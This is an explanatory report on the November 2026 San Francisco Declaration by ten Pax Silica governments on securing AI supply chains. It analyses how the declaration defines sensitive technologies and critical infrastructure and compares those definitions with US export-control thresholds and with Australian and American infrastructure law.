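# What the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains commits its ten signatories to

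## The declaration, its signatories and the initiative behind it

The San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity is a joint statement by ten governments on protecting the technologies and infrastructure behind artificial intelligence (AI). The United States signed it in San Francisco on 15 November 2026 together with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In it they describe the goods, know-how and physical systems they want to protect, and they propose five working groups to continue the work. The declaration belongs to Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains that the US State Department launched in December 2025 and still leads.

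The San Francisco Declaration is easy to confuse with Pax Silica's founding statement, the Pax Silica Declaration, which more than twice as many governments have signed. The Philippines, for instance, signed the founding declaration in April 2026 and is to host a large industrial zone under the initiative, but it did not sign the San Francisco Declaration.

### What an AI supply chain is

An AI supply chain includes everything needed to build and run AI, from minerals to software. For a single AI chip, it starts with quartz, a form of silica. Refiners turn the quartz into very pure silicon, and wafer makers, the largest of which are Japanese, grow it into crystals and slice them into thin discs. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia, in California, design the chip's circuits. A factory, most often one of TSMC's in Taiwan, then prints the circuits onto the disc layer by layer, using machines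 from the Dutch company ASML and many gases, chemicals and metals. South Korean firms supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Other plants package the parts, test them and mount them in servers, which travel by air or sea and through customs to a data centre. The chip needs electricity, cooling and a fibre-optic connection there before it can run a model.

A failure at one of these steps can hold up all the later ones, and no country has every step on its own soil. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, who runs Pax Silica, made this point to the Financial Times, saying that design expertise, chipmaking equipment and the harbour from which the finished chips leave "can all be in different countries", according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. Bean, a fellow at the think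 tank ORF America, defines the chain broadly in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, including undersea cables and satellites, intellectual property, electricity and water alongside chips and data centres. Bean concludes that even the United States cannot secure all of it alone, which is the case for a coalition.

### How Pax Silica began

The name Pax Silica combines *pax*, Latin for peace, with silica, the compound refined into silicon, according to The Korea Times (2025), which drew on State Department material. Helberg chaired the first Pax Silica Summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. At its opening ceremony, Japan, the United States, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom signed the Pax Silica Declaration, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the “Pax Silica Summit”* (2025). Other participants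 did not sign that day. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* lists the Netherlands, the UAE, Canada, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, among those who attended. Taiwan took part as a guest.

In the founding declaration, the signatories wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on a supplier whose government could cut off the supply to get its way. They also undertook to address weak points in AI supply chains and to protect sensitive technologies. Evertiq (2026), an electronics trade publication, adds that they called for coordinated investment in infrastructure. Private companies were to provide much of the money and effort. The Korea Times places the declaration in the context of the Trump administration's wish for American "AI dominance" and its effort to counter China's control of critical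 minerals, the industrial raw materials whose supply is easily disrupted.

Governments at the summit also shared the slogan "economic security is national security, and national security is economic security", in NE Global's wording. Eleven months later, the ten signatories in San Francisco opened their declaration with a version of the same idea.

Bean calls the arrangement a hub-and-spoke model, with the United States at the centre. Everybody signs one general declaration, and the United States makes separate bilateral agreements with individual partners. Bean sees flexibility as the advantage, since Washington can ask each partner for what that partner does best. Bean also reports that critics find the initiative non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and odd in its membership, which leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean nonetheless thinks it is the best-placed group of its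 kind, and wanted to see concrete projects by its first anniversary in December 2026.

### From seven signatories to 24

Qatar and the UAE became the eighth and ninth signatories of the founding declaration in January 2026, according to the Hudson Institute. India signed in February, Sweden in March, Finland and the Philippines in April, and Norway in May, bringing the total to fourteen signatories.

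The largest group of new signatories joined at the second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. Open Magazine names ten: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the European Union. They brought the total to 24 (23 countries and the EU), and Asia Society (2026) gives the same total. The European Commission, the EU's executive, signed on the EU's behalf. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), it presented the step as a contribution to Europe's own "tech sovereignty".

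Other sources give different totals, and most of the differences come from timing or definition. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports nine new parties, based on an announcement on the summit's first day. A day later, MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported ten, based on the State Department's published list. Kertai (2026), in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, counts 25 signatories by August, which is consistent with Italy joining at the end of July. Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

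At the June summit, 35 governments signed a separate Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026). MLex reports that signatories to this statement on AI policy commit themselves to growth-friendly policies over strict regulation. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) mistakenly treats those 35 governments as the membership of Pax Silica. Signing the joint statement does not make a government a signatory of the founding declaration, and signing either document does not make it a signatory of the San Francisco Declaration.

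### The signing in San Francisco

Helberg convened what the State Department called a Pax Silica Founders Retreat, where the ten governments signed the declaration on Sunday 15 November. The date comes from the State Department's press release, which the Indian news agency ANI summarised in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) gives the same date. Coverage continued through the following week, so a story's publication date is a poor guide to the signing date.

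The State Department presented the declaration as a move from the shared principles of the founding declaration to "a working partnership with a common baseline". It also used the unusual term "Super Intelligence (SI)" supply chains, where newspapers wrote "AI supply chains". Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses human ability, but the assets ANI lists are those of the existing industry, such as software, components, ports and energy networks, and nothing in its account limits the declaration to future kinds of system.

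Each of the ten signatories holds a different part of the supply chain. Asia Society credits India with chip-design talent and the capacity to process critical minerals. Bean also points to money, as plans for a Pax Silica investment fund involve SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the UAE. According to Middle East AI News, the UAE has also proposed a platform to verify where advanced American chips are and who is using them.

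| Government | Signed the founding declaration | What it brings to the AI supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| United States | December 2025 | Chip design, cloud computing and many of the leading AI developers |
| Japan | December 2025 | Silicon wafers, chipmaking chemicals and machinery, investment capital |
| South Korea | December 2025 | Memory chips and advanced chip factories |
| Australia | December 2025 | Lithium, rare earths and other minerals |
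| Israel | December 2025 | Chip design and cybersecurity |
| Singapore | December 2025 | One of the world's busiest ports, chip factories, investment capital |
| United Kingdom | December 2025 | Arm's processor designs and AI research |
| Qatar | January 2026 | Natural gas, and helium for chip factories |
| UAE | January 2026 | Energy and sites for data centres, investment capital |
| India | February 2026 | Chip-design engineers and mineral processing |

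As the middle column shows, the ten signatories are the first ten governments to have signed the Pax Silica Declaration, the seven founders and the three that joined next. The name of the retreat is a clue to the reason, though the United States evidently did not intend to stop with the early members.

### Who has not signed

By Kertai's August count, fifteen signatories of the founding declaration are missing from the San Francisco list. The Financial Times reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would probably sign soon. Open Magazine relayed the timing as "the following week", while the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, writing on Monday 16 November in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), relayed it as the week starting that day.

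It is unclear whether they signed. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a hostile commentary published on 25 November by the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still described the signatories as the United States and nine others. Bureaucracy Times also listed ten in an article published on 3 December, but the article is datelined 17 November and so proves little about the weeks in between. A European signatory may have joined late without attracting attention. As of early December 2026, the record supports a count of ten signatories.

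Some EU member states worried that Washington's proposed rules were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to set its own technology policy, according to 凤凰网's summary of the Financial Times report. The Commission's signature in June is not evidence either way, because it was on the founding declaration.

Taiwan is not among the ten signatories, and nobody seems to have expected it to be. It did not formally sign the founding declaration either. Startmag notes that Taiwan endorsed the principles through a separate joint statement, which is presumably why Bean counts it in the group and others leave it out.

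The absence of the Netherlands and Taiwan matters because they are the home governments of ASML and TSMC, whose machines and factories are on the chip's route. The ten signatories have advanced chip factories, including Samsung's in South Korea and TSMC's in Arizona, but those factories also buy their most advanced printing machines from ASML. A Dutch signature would therefore add more to the coalition's reach than the increase from ten signatories to eleven suggests.

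### What the declaration contains

The ten governments start from the premise that economic security is fundamental to national security, and that protecting AI supply chains takes more than one country. They then define two categories to protect. Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and means of production that could give a hostile actor a serious advantage. Critical infrastructure covers the ports, transport, communications, energy and digital systems that AI supply chains depend on.

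For both, the signatories call for stronger enforcement of national policies against undue access, influence or control. They do not name China. They also address economic coercion, supply disruptions and what they call non-market policies and practices, and they want more diverse and trusted sources of supply. The Financial Times connected this last concern above all with rare earths and other critical minerals. The five proposed working groups would deal with innovation policy, the adoption of AI across the economy, supply-chain cooperation, secure hubs for trade and industry, and the security and resilience of the technology itself. The text closes by affirming that protecting all this is "a shared endeavour". According to 凤凰网, the declaration creates neither a common list of controlled technologies nor a legally binding system of joint export controls.

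## Sensitive technologies: the definition, and whether there is a list

The earlier Pax Silica Declaration recognised the importance of protecting "sensitive technologies" but did not define the term. The San Francisco Declaration defines it much more broadly than the lists that exporters and customs officers use, and it can be hard to tell whether a particular machine, file or employee falls under the definition.

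### The parts of the definition

The definition covers goods, software, materials, components, knowledge, production inputs and manufacturing capabilities, according to ANI's summary in Times of Oman, the fullest account of the wording. In the chip industry, a finished server is a good, the program that lays out a circuit is software, and the light-sensitive chemical on a silicon disc is a production input. An engineer's understanding of why a batch of chips failed is knowledge, and a working factory is a manufacturing capability. Very little in the industry falls outside these headings. Their main effect is to treat intangible things the same way as physical ones.

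A sensitive technology must also be essential to AI supply chains. This excludes much military technology, such as torpedoes or the coatings on stealth aircraft, which governments guard for other reasons. It excludes much less within the AI industry, where the lack of a gas or a machine can stop a factory.

The rest of the definition is based on potential harm. In ANI's account, sensitive technologies include those whose "theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors" could give those actors a significant military or intelligence advantage or "undue economic leverage" over other countries, or could otherwise endanger national and economic security. The last category is broad enough to cover almost any case that the more specific harms miss. In *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24, 박 (2026) quotes a line from the declaration that mentions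 only military and intelligence advantages.

The San Francisco Declaration's definition requires only that the harm be possible. The words "significant" and "undue" set a higher threshold for its size, but no account of the text gives a measure for either word.

The word "acquisition" is the hardest to interpret. Theft and illicit transfer are illegal, but a hostile actor can also acquire technology legally, by buying a machine, taking over a company or downloading a file. ANI's wording seems to include legal purchases. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times report, describes the concern as illegal acquisition or transfer, which would exclude legal purchases. The Korean sentence that 박 quotes allows both readings. ANI's version is more plausible, because export controls and investment screening exist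 largely to stop sales that would otherwise be legal. Under that reading, however, the definition covers much ordinary trade.

### Who applies the test

Accounts of the declaration mention no committee, secretariat or court to decide what counts as a sensitive technology. The signatories rely on national policies, so each country's existing authorities still decide. For exports from the United States, that is mainly the Commerce Department. In Japan, it is the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry.

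These authorities can disagree about the same item, and one government can change its own position. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful AI chip that US rules had kept out of China, to approved Chinese customers. The administration had changed its view of whether selling the same chip was worth the risk, and another signatory could not use the declaration's definition to determine which of the two views was right.

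### Did the signatories agree on a list?

ANI, working from the State Department's release, describes "a common framework for identifying" sensitive technologies, which is not yet a list of them. Other press coverage suggests that the governments are compiling a list. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) describes a joint effort to "identify and safeguard" AI technologies, and Open Magazine writes that the agreement "seeks to identify" the critical ones. Both were relaying the Financial Times.

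InternetUA's summary offers a way to reconcile these accounts. It says the agreement should help countries determine which technologies are especially sensitive, and that Helberg expects easier sharing of information about parts of the supply chain that need more suppliers. On this reading, each government would identify sensitive technologies for itself, using a shared description and exchanging some information with the others.

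The signatories defined a category of sensitive technologies but did not adopt a list of them, and no account of the text mentions a promise to draw one up. The proposed working groups could still produce a list, but Bureaucracy Times points out that the declaration does not specify how the signatories will carry out their commitments.

A common list would have a precedent in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states founded in 1996. It maintains a detailed list of goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses, which its members apply through their own laws. Six of the ten signatories are members (the United States, Australia, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom). The other four are Israel, Singapore, Qatar and the UAE, though Israel and Singapore model their national lists on Wassenaar's. Members decide by consensus, and Russia is one of them, so additions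 can be slow or impossible. Since 2022 several members have put their own controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines without waiting for the group. The ten signatories could in principle agree on such controls faster, but they have not said that they will.

### How a control list works

The declaration's definition lacks the measurable criteria that the US Commerce Control List uses. The list's entry for advanced chips, 3A090, describes them by numbers that an exporter can take from a data sheet, and it does not mention hostile actors or economic leverage.

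The main number is total processing performance. To calculate it, the exporter takes the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second and multiplies it by the length, in bits, of the numbers that the chip is processing:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so the exporter repeats the calculation for each bit length and uses the highest result. A second measure, performance density, is the total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could get round the rule by using many small, efficient chips instead of a few large ones.

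A data-centre chip falls under the stricter part of the entry, 3A090.a, if it meets either of these conditions:

- total processing performance of 4,800 or more
- total processing performance of 1,600 or more, with a performance density of 5.92 or more

Somewhat weaker chips fall under 3A090.b, again if they meet either condition:

- total processing performance from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a performance density from 1.6 up to 5.92
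- total processing performance of 1,600 or more, with a performance density from 3.2 up to 5.92

A chip not designed or marketed for data centres, such as a gaming graphics chip, is outside the entry unless it reaches 4,800.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold, so the chip is on the list whatever its density. For two other Nvidia chips, the exporter also needs to know the density.

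| Nvidia chip | Total processing performance | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | On the list (3A090.a), by total performance |
| L4 | about 1,940 | 294 | 6.6 | On the list (3A090.a), by density |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 814 | 2.9 | Below every threshold |

The exporter then checks the destination and the customer, because not every export of a listed chip needs a licence. The United States already required licences for many destinations, including China, Qatar and the UAE. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security that took effect on 19 November, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the new requirement if they meet reporting conditions.

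The performance thresholds above date from October 2023. The changes the bureau summarises in its new rule concern destinations, data centres and chip factories, not chip performance. But the rule also amends the part of the regulations that contains the control list, so an exporter would check the entry's current text before shipping.

Singapore is one of the five countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security says present a higher than normal risk of diversion, meaning that someone might pass the chips on to a forbidden buyer. It had signed the San Francisco Declaration as an "aligned partner" only four days earlier. Evidently, a shared definition of sensitive technologies does not oblige the United States to trust every other signatory with them.

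The same rule also covers a case that the declaration's definition may miss. A Chinese company can rent computing time from a data centre abroad without ever possessing a chip. This is a service, and services are not among the kinds of thing that ANI lists. The American rule requires a licence for the chips when they go to an overseas data centre that supplies significant computing power to such companies. It makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, which is a finer distinction than the declaration's general definition can make.

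Precise thresholds can also miss important capabilities, as the H20 shows. Nvidia made this chip for the Chinese market after the 2023 rules, and it falls about 30 points short of the 2,400 threshold. But it has fast memory, which matters a great deal for running AI models and which the entry's two numbers for processors do not measure. In April 2025 the US government still told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, in effect applying a test of harm instead of the thresholds.

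### Chip design as protected knowledge

To design a chip, engineers decide what its parts will do and describe its behaviour in a specialised programming language. Software turns this description into logic gates, places billions of transistors and lays out the wires between them. The engineers simulate the result, correct it many times and send a file to the factory. Anyone with this file and a factory with a matching production process could make the chip, and the file can leave a country without passing through a port.

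The design software comes mostly from Synopsys and Cadence, both in California, and from a US-based division of the German company Siemens. This gives the United States a strong position. In May 2025 it told the three companies that they needed licences to sell to China. It lifted the requirement in July as part of a trade truce, although the software was presumably no less sensitive by then.

Few companies design a whole chip themselves. Many license ready-made processor designs from Arm, a company in Cambridge, England, majority-owned by SoftBank of Japan. Arm's customers are buying knowledge, in the form of a design they can build into their own chips. In 2022 the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell its most powerful server designs to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, because it had concluded that the American and British governments, both of which later signed the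 declaration, would not grant licences.

The engineers' know-how is harder to define because much of it is not written down, such as which shortcuts fail, how to find the cause of an error and what a factory's process can tolerate. Nvidia, Intel and other American companies employ large design teams in India and Israel, which is why both countries matter to the coalition although neither has a factory for the most advanced AI chips. A single chip may therefore combine Californian software, a British processor design and the work of engineers in Bengaluru and Haifa. If one country protects its part carefully and another does not, a hostile actor will target the second.

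Control lists cover knowledge, but they usually tie it to a product. The US list controls the technical information needed to develop or produce a listed chip, so it covers a detailed plan for a chip like the H100 but not a university textbook on circuits. The declaration makes no such link. Under its wording, knowledge about a chip that falls below every control threshold, such as a method for making ordinary memory chips with fewer defects, can still be sensitive.

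Factories face a related problem, because they often make chips without knowing what the customer will do with them. US rules deal with this through presumptions, under which a factory must treat an advanced logic chip as controlled unless certain facts show otherwise. In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reduced the number of ways to overcome these presumptions for chip designers in places that need a licence for AI chips.

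### Four hard cases

The newest chipmaking machines clearly meet the definition. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has never allowed one to go to China. In *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue that the United States must rally its partners to keep China from getting equipment that is critical to its military ambitions. The harm they want to prevent is almost exactly the one the signatories describe.

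Older chipmaking machines are harder to classify. Factories use them to make chips for cars and washing machines, but the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has also used them to make fairly advanced processors by printing the same layer several times. Whether such a machine brings a "significant" military advantage depends on the model, the buyer and what else the buyer owns. Japan made its own decision in 2023, when it added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list. Another signatory could accept the same definition and control different equipment.

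**Freely downloadable model weights.** Weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. If a hostile actor stole the weights of an unreleased frontier model, this would clearly meet the definition. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, downloading them is not theft or illicit transfer. It is still acquisition, so the weights might count under ANI's wording, but protecting them would be pointless because nobody can recall the copies.

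The harm also depends on what the hostile actor already has, because a free American model gives little advantage to a country whose own models are as good. InternetUA reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts think China could lead the world in developing large language models by 2030, with the United States ahead only in the most powerful base models.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Biden administration added the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to the US export control list, but exempted weights that their developers had published. The government never enforced the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has now formally rescinded it. The declaration contains no equivalent, so its text leaves unclear whether published weights count as sensitive technologies, though in practice they almost certainly do not.

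An engineer who moves from a Korean chipmaker to a Chinese one and takes confidential files along has clearly committed theft. In 2023, South Korean prosecutors indicted a former Samsung executive for allegedly using the company's factory plans to build a copy of the factory in China. A move from a British company to a Japanese one clearly raises no issue under the declaration, as long as neither employer is a front for somebody else.

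An engineer who takes nothing but twenty years of experience to a new employer still brings knowledge, possibly very valuable knowledge. Most legal systems let people use their general skills in a new job, but these are hard to separate from a former employer's secrets when one person knows both. Since 2022, US rules have required Americans to obtain a licence before they help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. These rules restrict what a person may do, which avoids having to decide which parts of the person's knowledge are sensitive. Nothing in the accounts of the declaration suggests that the other nine governments agreed to do the same. It is unclear whether "sensitive technologies" covers an engineer's experience, and this is where a broad reading would harm individuals most.

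The Japanese company Ajinomoto makes nearly all of the insulating film used in the packages of high-performance processors. The film has almost no military use, and a hostile actor who bought a few rolls would gain nothing. In this sense, the film is not sensitive.

The answer changes if the hostile actor buys the company that makes the film. It could then hold up the production of processors everywhere, which is surely "undue economic leverage". The signatories count manufacturing capabilities as well as components, so the capacity to make the film can be a sensitive technology even though the film is not. Investment screening would be more appropriate than a licence for each roll. If a hostile actor already controlled the only supplier, it would already have the capability, and the problem would be dependence, as with some critical minerals.

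### For and against a broad definition

The main argument for a broad definition is that governments do not know in advance which technologies will matter. A list drawn up in 2020 would probably have left out model weights and might have missed the fast memory that makes the H20 useful. Companies can adapt to any published threshold within months, while governments take much longer to amend a regulation. A test based on harm does not go out of date in this way.

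A broad definition also suits a group whose members control such different things. A list of chips and machines would cover much of what Japan and South Korea control but very little of what Qatar does. The declaration is only a starting point for cooperation. Governments that want to warn each other about a suspicious takeover or a leak of design files need a common idea of what to look for, and a few lines of general wording are probably enough for that.

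The argument against a broad definition is that businesses and officials have to decide about particular items. An exporter can work out in a few minutes whether a chip reaches the 4,800 threshold, but not whether a chemical might someday give an unnamed government undue leverage. A cautious company may therefore refuse legitimate customers. A category that covers most of the industry also gives little guidance on priorities, since inspectors and security services cannot watch everything equally closely.

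A broad definition also leaves room for abuse. A government could describe a commercial rival as a threat to economic security and protect its own companies in the name of the coalition. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily goes further and accuses the signatories of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain, and of building an exclusive circle under the cover of security. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the matter, and the declaration does not itself block any shipments. But some EU member states are also worried about the scope.

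The case for a broad definition is convincing as long as the ten governments use it only to decide what to discuss. It is much weaker if an official uses the definition to refuse a licence or stop a hire. The signatories would then need something closer to the American entry, with its numbers and exceptions. Without negotiating a full list, they could start by agreeing on a few examples, including some of what is not sensitive. Companies would learn more from those examples than from another adjective in the definition.

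## Critical infrastructure: energy, ports, transport and networks

Sensitive technologies need electricity to run, ports and airports to reach buyers, and networks to carry data. The San Francisco Declaration covers these systems in its second protected category, critical infrastructure. Most of them also serve hospitals, supermarkets and homes, so it is harder to say which part belongs to AI than it is with a chip or a design file.

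### What the definition covers

According to ANI's summary in Times of Oman, critical infrastructure means the physical and digital systems that support AI supply chains and essential services. ANI lists ports, terminals, transport networks, communications and logistics systems, information technology, energy networks, and digital platforms for "coordination and management". Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) gives a shorter list with the same main headings. Finished chips and servers usually travel by air, but neither list includes airports, which presumably count as part of the transport networks.

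The signatories name four dangers to these systems: disruption, degradation, hostile control and the unauthorised exposure of data. A storm that closes a port disrupts it. A substation that carries less power each year because nobody maintains it has degraded. A foreign owner who can order a port's crane drivers to stop has control, and someone who copies customs declarations can learn which companies are buying which chips. In each case, as with sensitive technologies, the possible harm to the signatories' economies and essential services has to be "significant".

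The first two dangers do not require a hostile actor, since an earthquake can damage critical infrastructure as badly as a saboteur can. With sensitive technologies, by contrast, the harm comes from a hostile actor acquiring them.

Neither ANI nor Radar Digital mentions data centres. Data centres almost certainly count as information technology infrastructure, since a definition of AI's infrastructure would make little sense without them. In September 2024 the British government designated them as critical national infrastructure in their own right.

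### How Australian and American law differ

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers eleven sectors, from energy and transport to food, health care and universities. Within each sector it defines classes of asset, often by numerical thresholds. For example, an electricity network is critical if it serves at least 100,000 customers. The Act lists the critical ports by name, including Darwin.

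Australian law treats a commercial data centre as critical if it mainly stores or processes data for a government, or business-critical data for the operator of another critical asset. A data centre that only trained models for a foreign AI company could fall outside that definition, although the declaration's signatories would surely want to protect it.

American law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Since 2013 the federal government has divided it into sixteen sectors. Data centres have no sector of their own and fall mainly under the information technology sector.

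The American definition is limited to infrastructure being incapacitated or destroyed, while the declaration's wording also covers a port that runs perfectly but whose operator passes shipping records to a foreign intelligence service. At least one signatory, Australia, already takes account of breaches of confidentiality in its law.

Neither summary of the declaration mentions water, but both national lists include it. Many data centres use water for cooling, and chip factories need large amounts of extremely pure water to rinse silicon discs between manufacturing steps. Water could still qualify as an essential service, but its omission is odd in a list of AI's physical foundations that includes logistics platforms.

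| | San Francisco Declaration | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Systems behind AI supply chains and essential services | 11 sectors, divided into classes of asset | 16 sectors |
| Data centres | Not named in press accounts | Critical if they serve governments or other critical assets | Mainly in the information technology sector |
| Water | Not named in press accounts | Included | Included |
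| Numerical thresholds | None reported | Yes, for some classes of asset | Only in rules for particular sectors |
| Duties on operators | None reported | Yes, under the Act | Yes, under separate laws for particular sectors |

National laws also impose duties on operators. In Australia, owners and operators of many critical assets must give the government details of who owns and controls the assets. Many must also report a cyberattack within 12 hours if it has a significant impact, and some must keep a written programme for managing risks. In the United States, operators' duties come from separate laws rather than from the list of sectors. Grid companies must follow security standards or face fines that can exceed a million dollars a day for each violation, and port facilities need security plans that the Coast Guard has approved.

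The declaration is addressed to governments, so it creates no new paperwork for a port manager in Singapore or a grid engineer in Osaka. They will notice a change only if a government tightens its own rules or enforces them more strictly.

### Why energy networks belong on the list

AI's need for electricity was already a theme of the founding *Pax Silica Declaration*, which expected growth in AI to drive "historic opportunity and demand for energy". A single rack of 72 recent Nvidia processors draws about 120 kilowatts, roughly as much as a hundred American homes. The largest new data-centre sites are designed for a gigawatt or more. Running all year at full load, a one-gigawatt site would use:

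1 gigawatt × 8,760 hours = 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or about 8.8 terawatt-hours

The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of global electricity. One such site would have added about 2% to the data-centre total. The agency expected demand to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses. These figures include ordinary computing such as e-mail and video, but the agency identified AI as the main reason for the growth.

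Data centres use a larger share of electricity in some countries than the global average. They used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which estimated that the share could reach 12% by 2028. In Singapore, the share was about 7% in 2020. The government there stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began to allow them again in 2022, under stricter conditions.

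Electricity passes through several transformers between a power station and a data centre. One raises the voltage so that the power can travel long distances with little loss, and others lower it near the customer. A large transformer can weigh several hundred tonnes. Manufacturers build most large transformers to order, using a special steel that few companies make. A utility cannot assume that a transformer from a similar substation will fit.

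The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that the United States would have 30% fewer power transformers than it needed that year, and that imports would provide about 80% of the supply. Buyers waited an average of 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, and 144 weeks for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid. A company can build a data centre in less time, so the wait for transformers may determine when it can switch on the chips.

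Long waits also make an attack more damaging. In April 2013, gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, which helps supply Silicon Valley, and knocked out 17 large transformers. The utility prevented a blackout by rerouting power but needed 27 days to repair the substation. American regulators then required the owners of the most important substations to assess physical threats and prepare security plans.

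These are good reasons to include energy networks. South Korea and Japan are major makers of transformers, and an agreement among the ten governments to share spares, or to give priority to a signatory after an attack, would probably help American data centres more than further wording about vigilance. No account of the declaration mentions such an agreement.

### Cranes, scanners and shipping data

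*Strategic Shores* (Bryja, 2026), a set of case studies for the Washington think tank CSIS, treats seaports as an important arena of strategic competition. The cases are in Panama, Peru, Sri Lanka and Greece, none of which signed the San Francisco Declaration. But the same competition takes place in signatory countries. COSCO, a Chinese state-owned shipping company, opened a container terminal in Abu Dhabi in 2018, and a Hong Kong company has run Felixstowe, Britain's largest container port, since the 1990s.

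A port can also depend on China without having a Chinese operator. The Shanghai company ZPMC made about 80% of the cranes that move containers between ship and shore in American ports. Many of these cranes have remote connections for maintenance, which an intruder could use to watch cargo or stop work. In a February 2024 advisory, the US Maritime Administration (MARAD) singled out Chinese cranes, Chinese cargo scanners and a Chinese logistics platform called LOGINK. MARAD's current warning, *2026-007-Worldwide-Worldwide-Foreign Adversarial Technological, Physical, and Cyber Influence* (2026), replaced an advisory from 2025.

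LOGINK is an example of a digital platform for "coordination and management". China's transport ministry oversees it, and shipping companies and ports use it to exchange information about vessels and cargo. It is the Chinese part of a regional data-sharing network that China set up in 2010 with Japan and South Korea, both now signatories. The data can help a factory plan for a ship's arrival, but it could also show a foreign government where a rival's supplies come from.

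Leaving such a network would have drawbacks, and the declaration prohibits only "undue" access, so Japan and South Korea could reasonably decide to share arrival times but not the contents of containers. The United States is more suspicious of LOGINK and has banned the Defense Department from contracting with ports that use it. The cargo-verification platform that the United States plans to launch first in Panama would provide a trusted alternative, but it would also concentrate a lot of shipping data in one system.

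### Darwin and Haifa

Two ports in signatory countries have attracted American complaints for years because of their Chinese operators.

| | Port of Darwin, Australia | Bayport terminal, Haifa, Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Public owner | Northern Territory government | State of Israel, through the Israel Ports Company |
| Operator | Landbridge, a private Chinese company | Shanghai International Port Group (SIPG), controlled by the city of Shanghai |
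| Contract | 99-year lease, signed in 2015 for A$506 million | Awarded in 2015, to run for 25 years from the opening in 2021 |
| Scheduled end | 2114 | 2046 |

The Northern Territory leased the port of Darwin to raise money, and federal rules at the time did not require the national government's approval. US Marines train near the city for part of every year, and President Obama complained that Australia had not told Washington about the lease in advance. Australian governments reviewed the lease in 2021 and 2023 and found no security reason to cancel it either time. In the second review, the government concluded that existing monitoring was good enough.

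Prime Minister Anthony Albanese nevertheless promised during the April 2025 election campaign to return the port to Australian hands, by compulsory acquisition if no private buyer came forward. He repeated the promise in January 2026, when Landbridge still held the lease and maintained that the port was not for sale. China's ambassador warned that Beijing would act to protect the company's interests.

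The Port of Darwin's connection with AI is fairly weak. It handles cattle, fuel, general cargo and some minerals, including lithium from a nearby mine in the past, but chips and servers for Australian data centres mostly arrive elsewhere. The main concern about the port is military. Darwin easily meets the declaration's definition if supporting essential services is enough. If the definition requires a system to support AI supply chains, the port qualifies mainly because of minerals, including rare earths that companies hope to export through it later.

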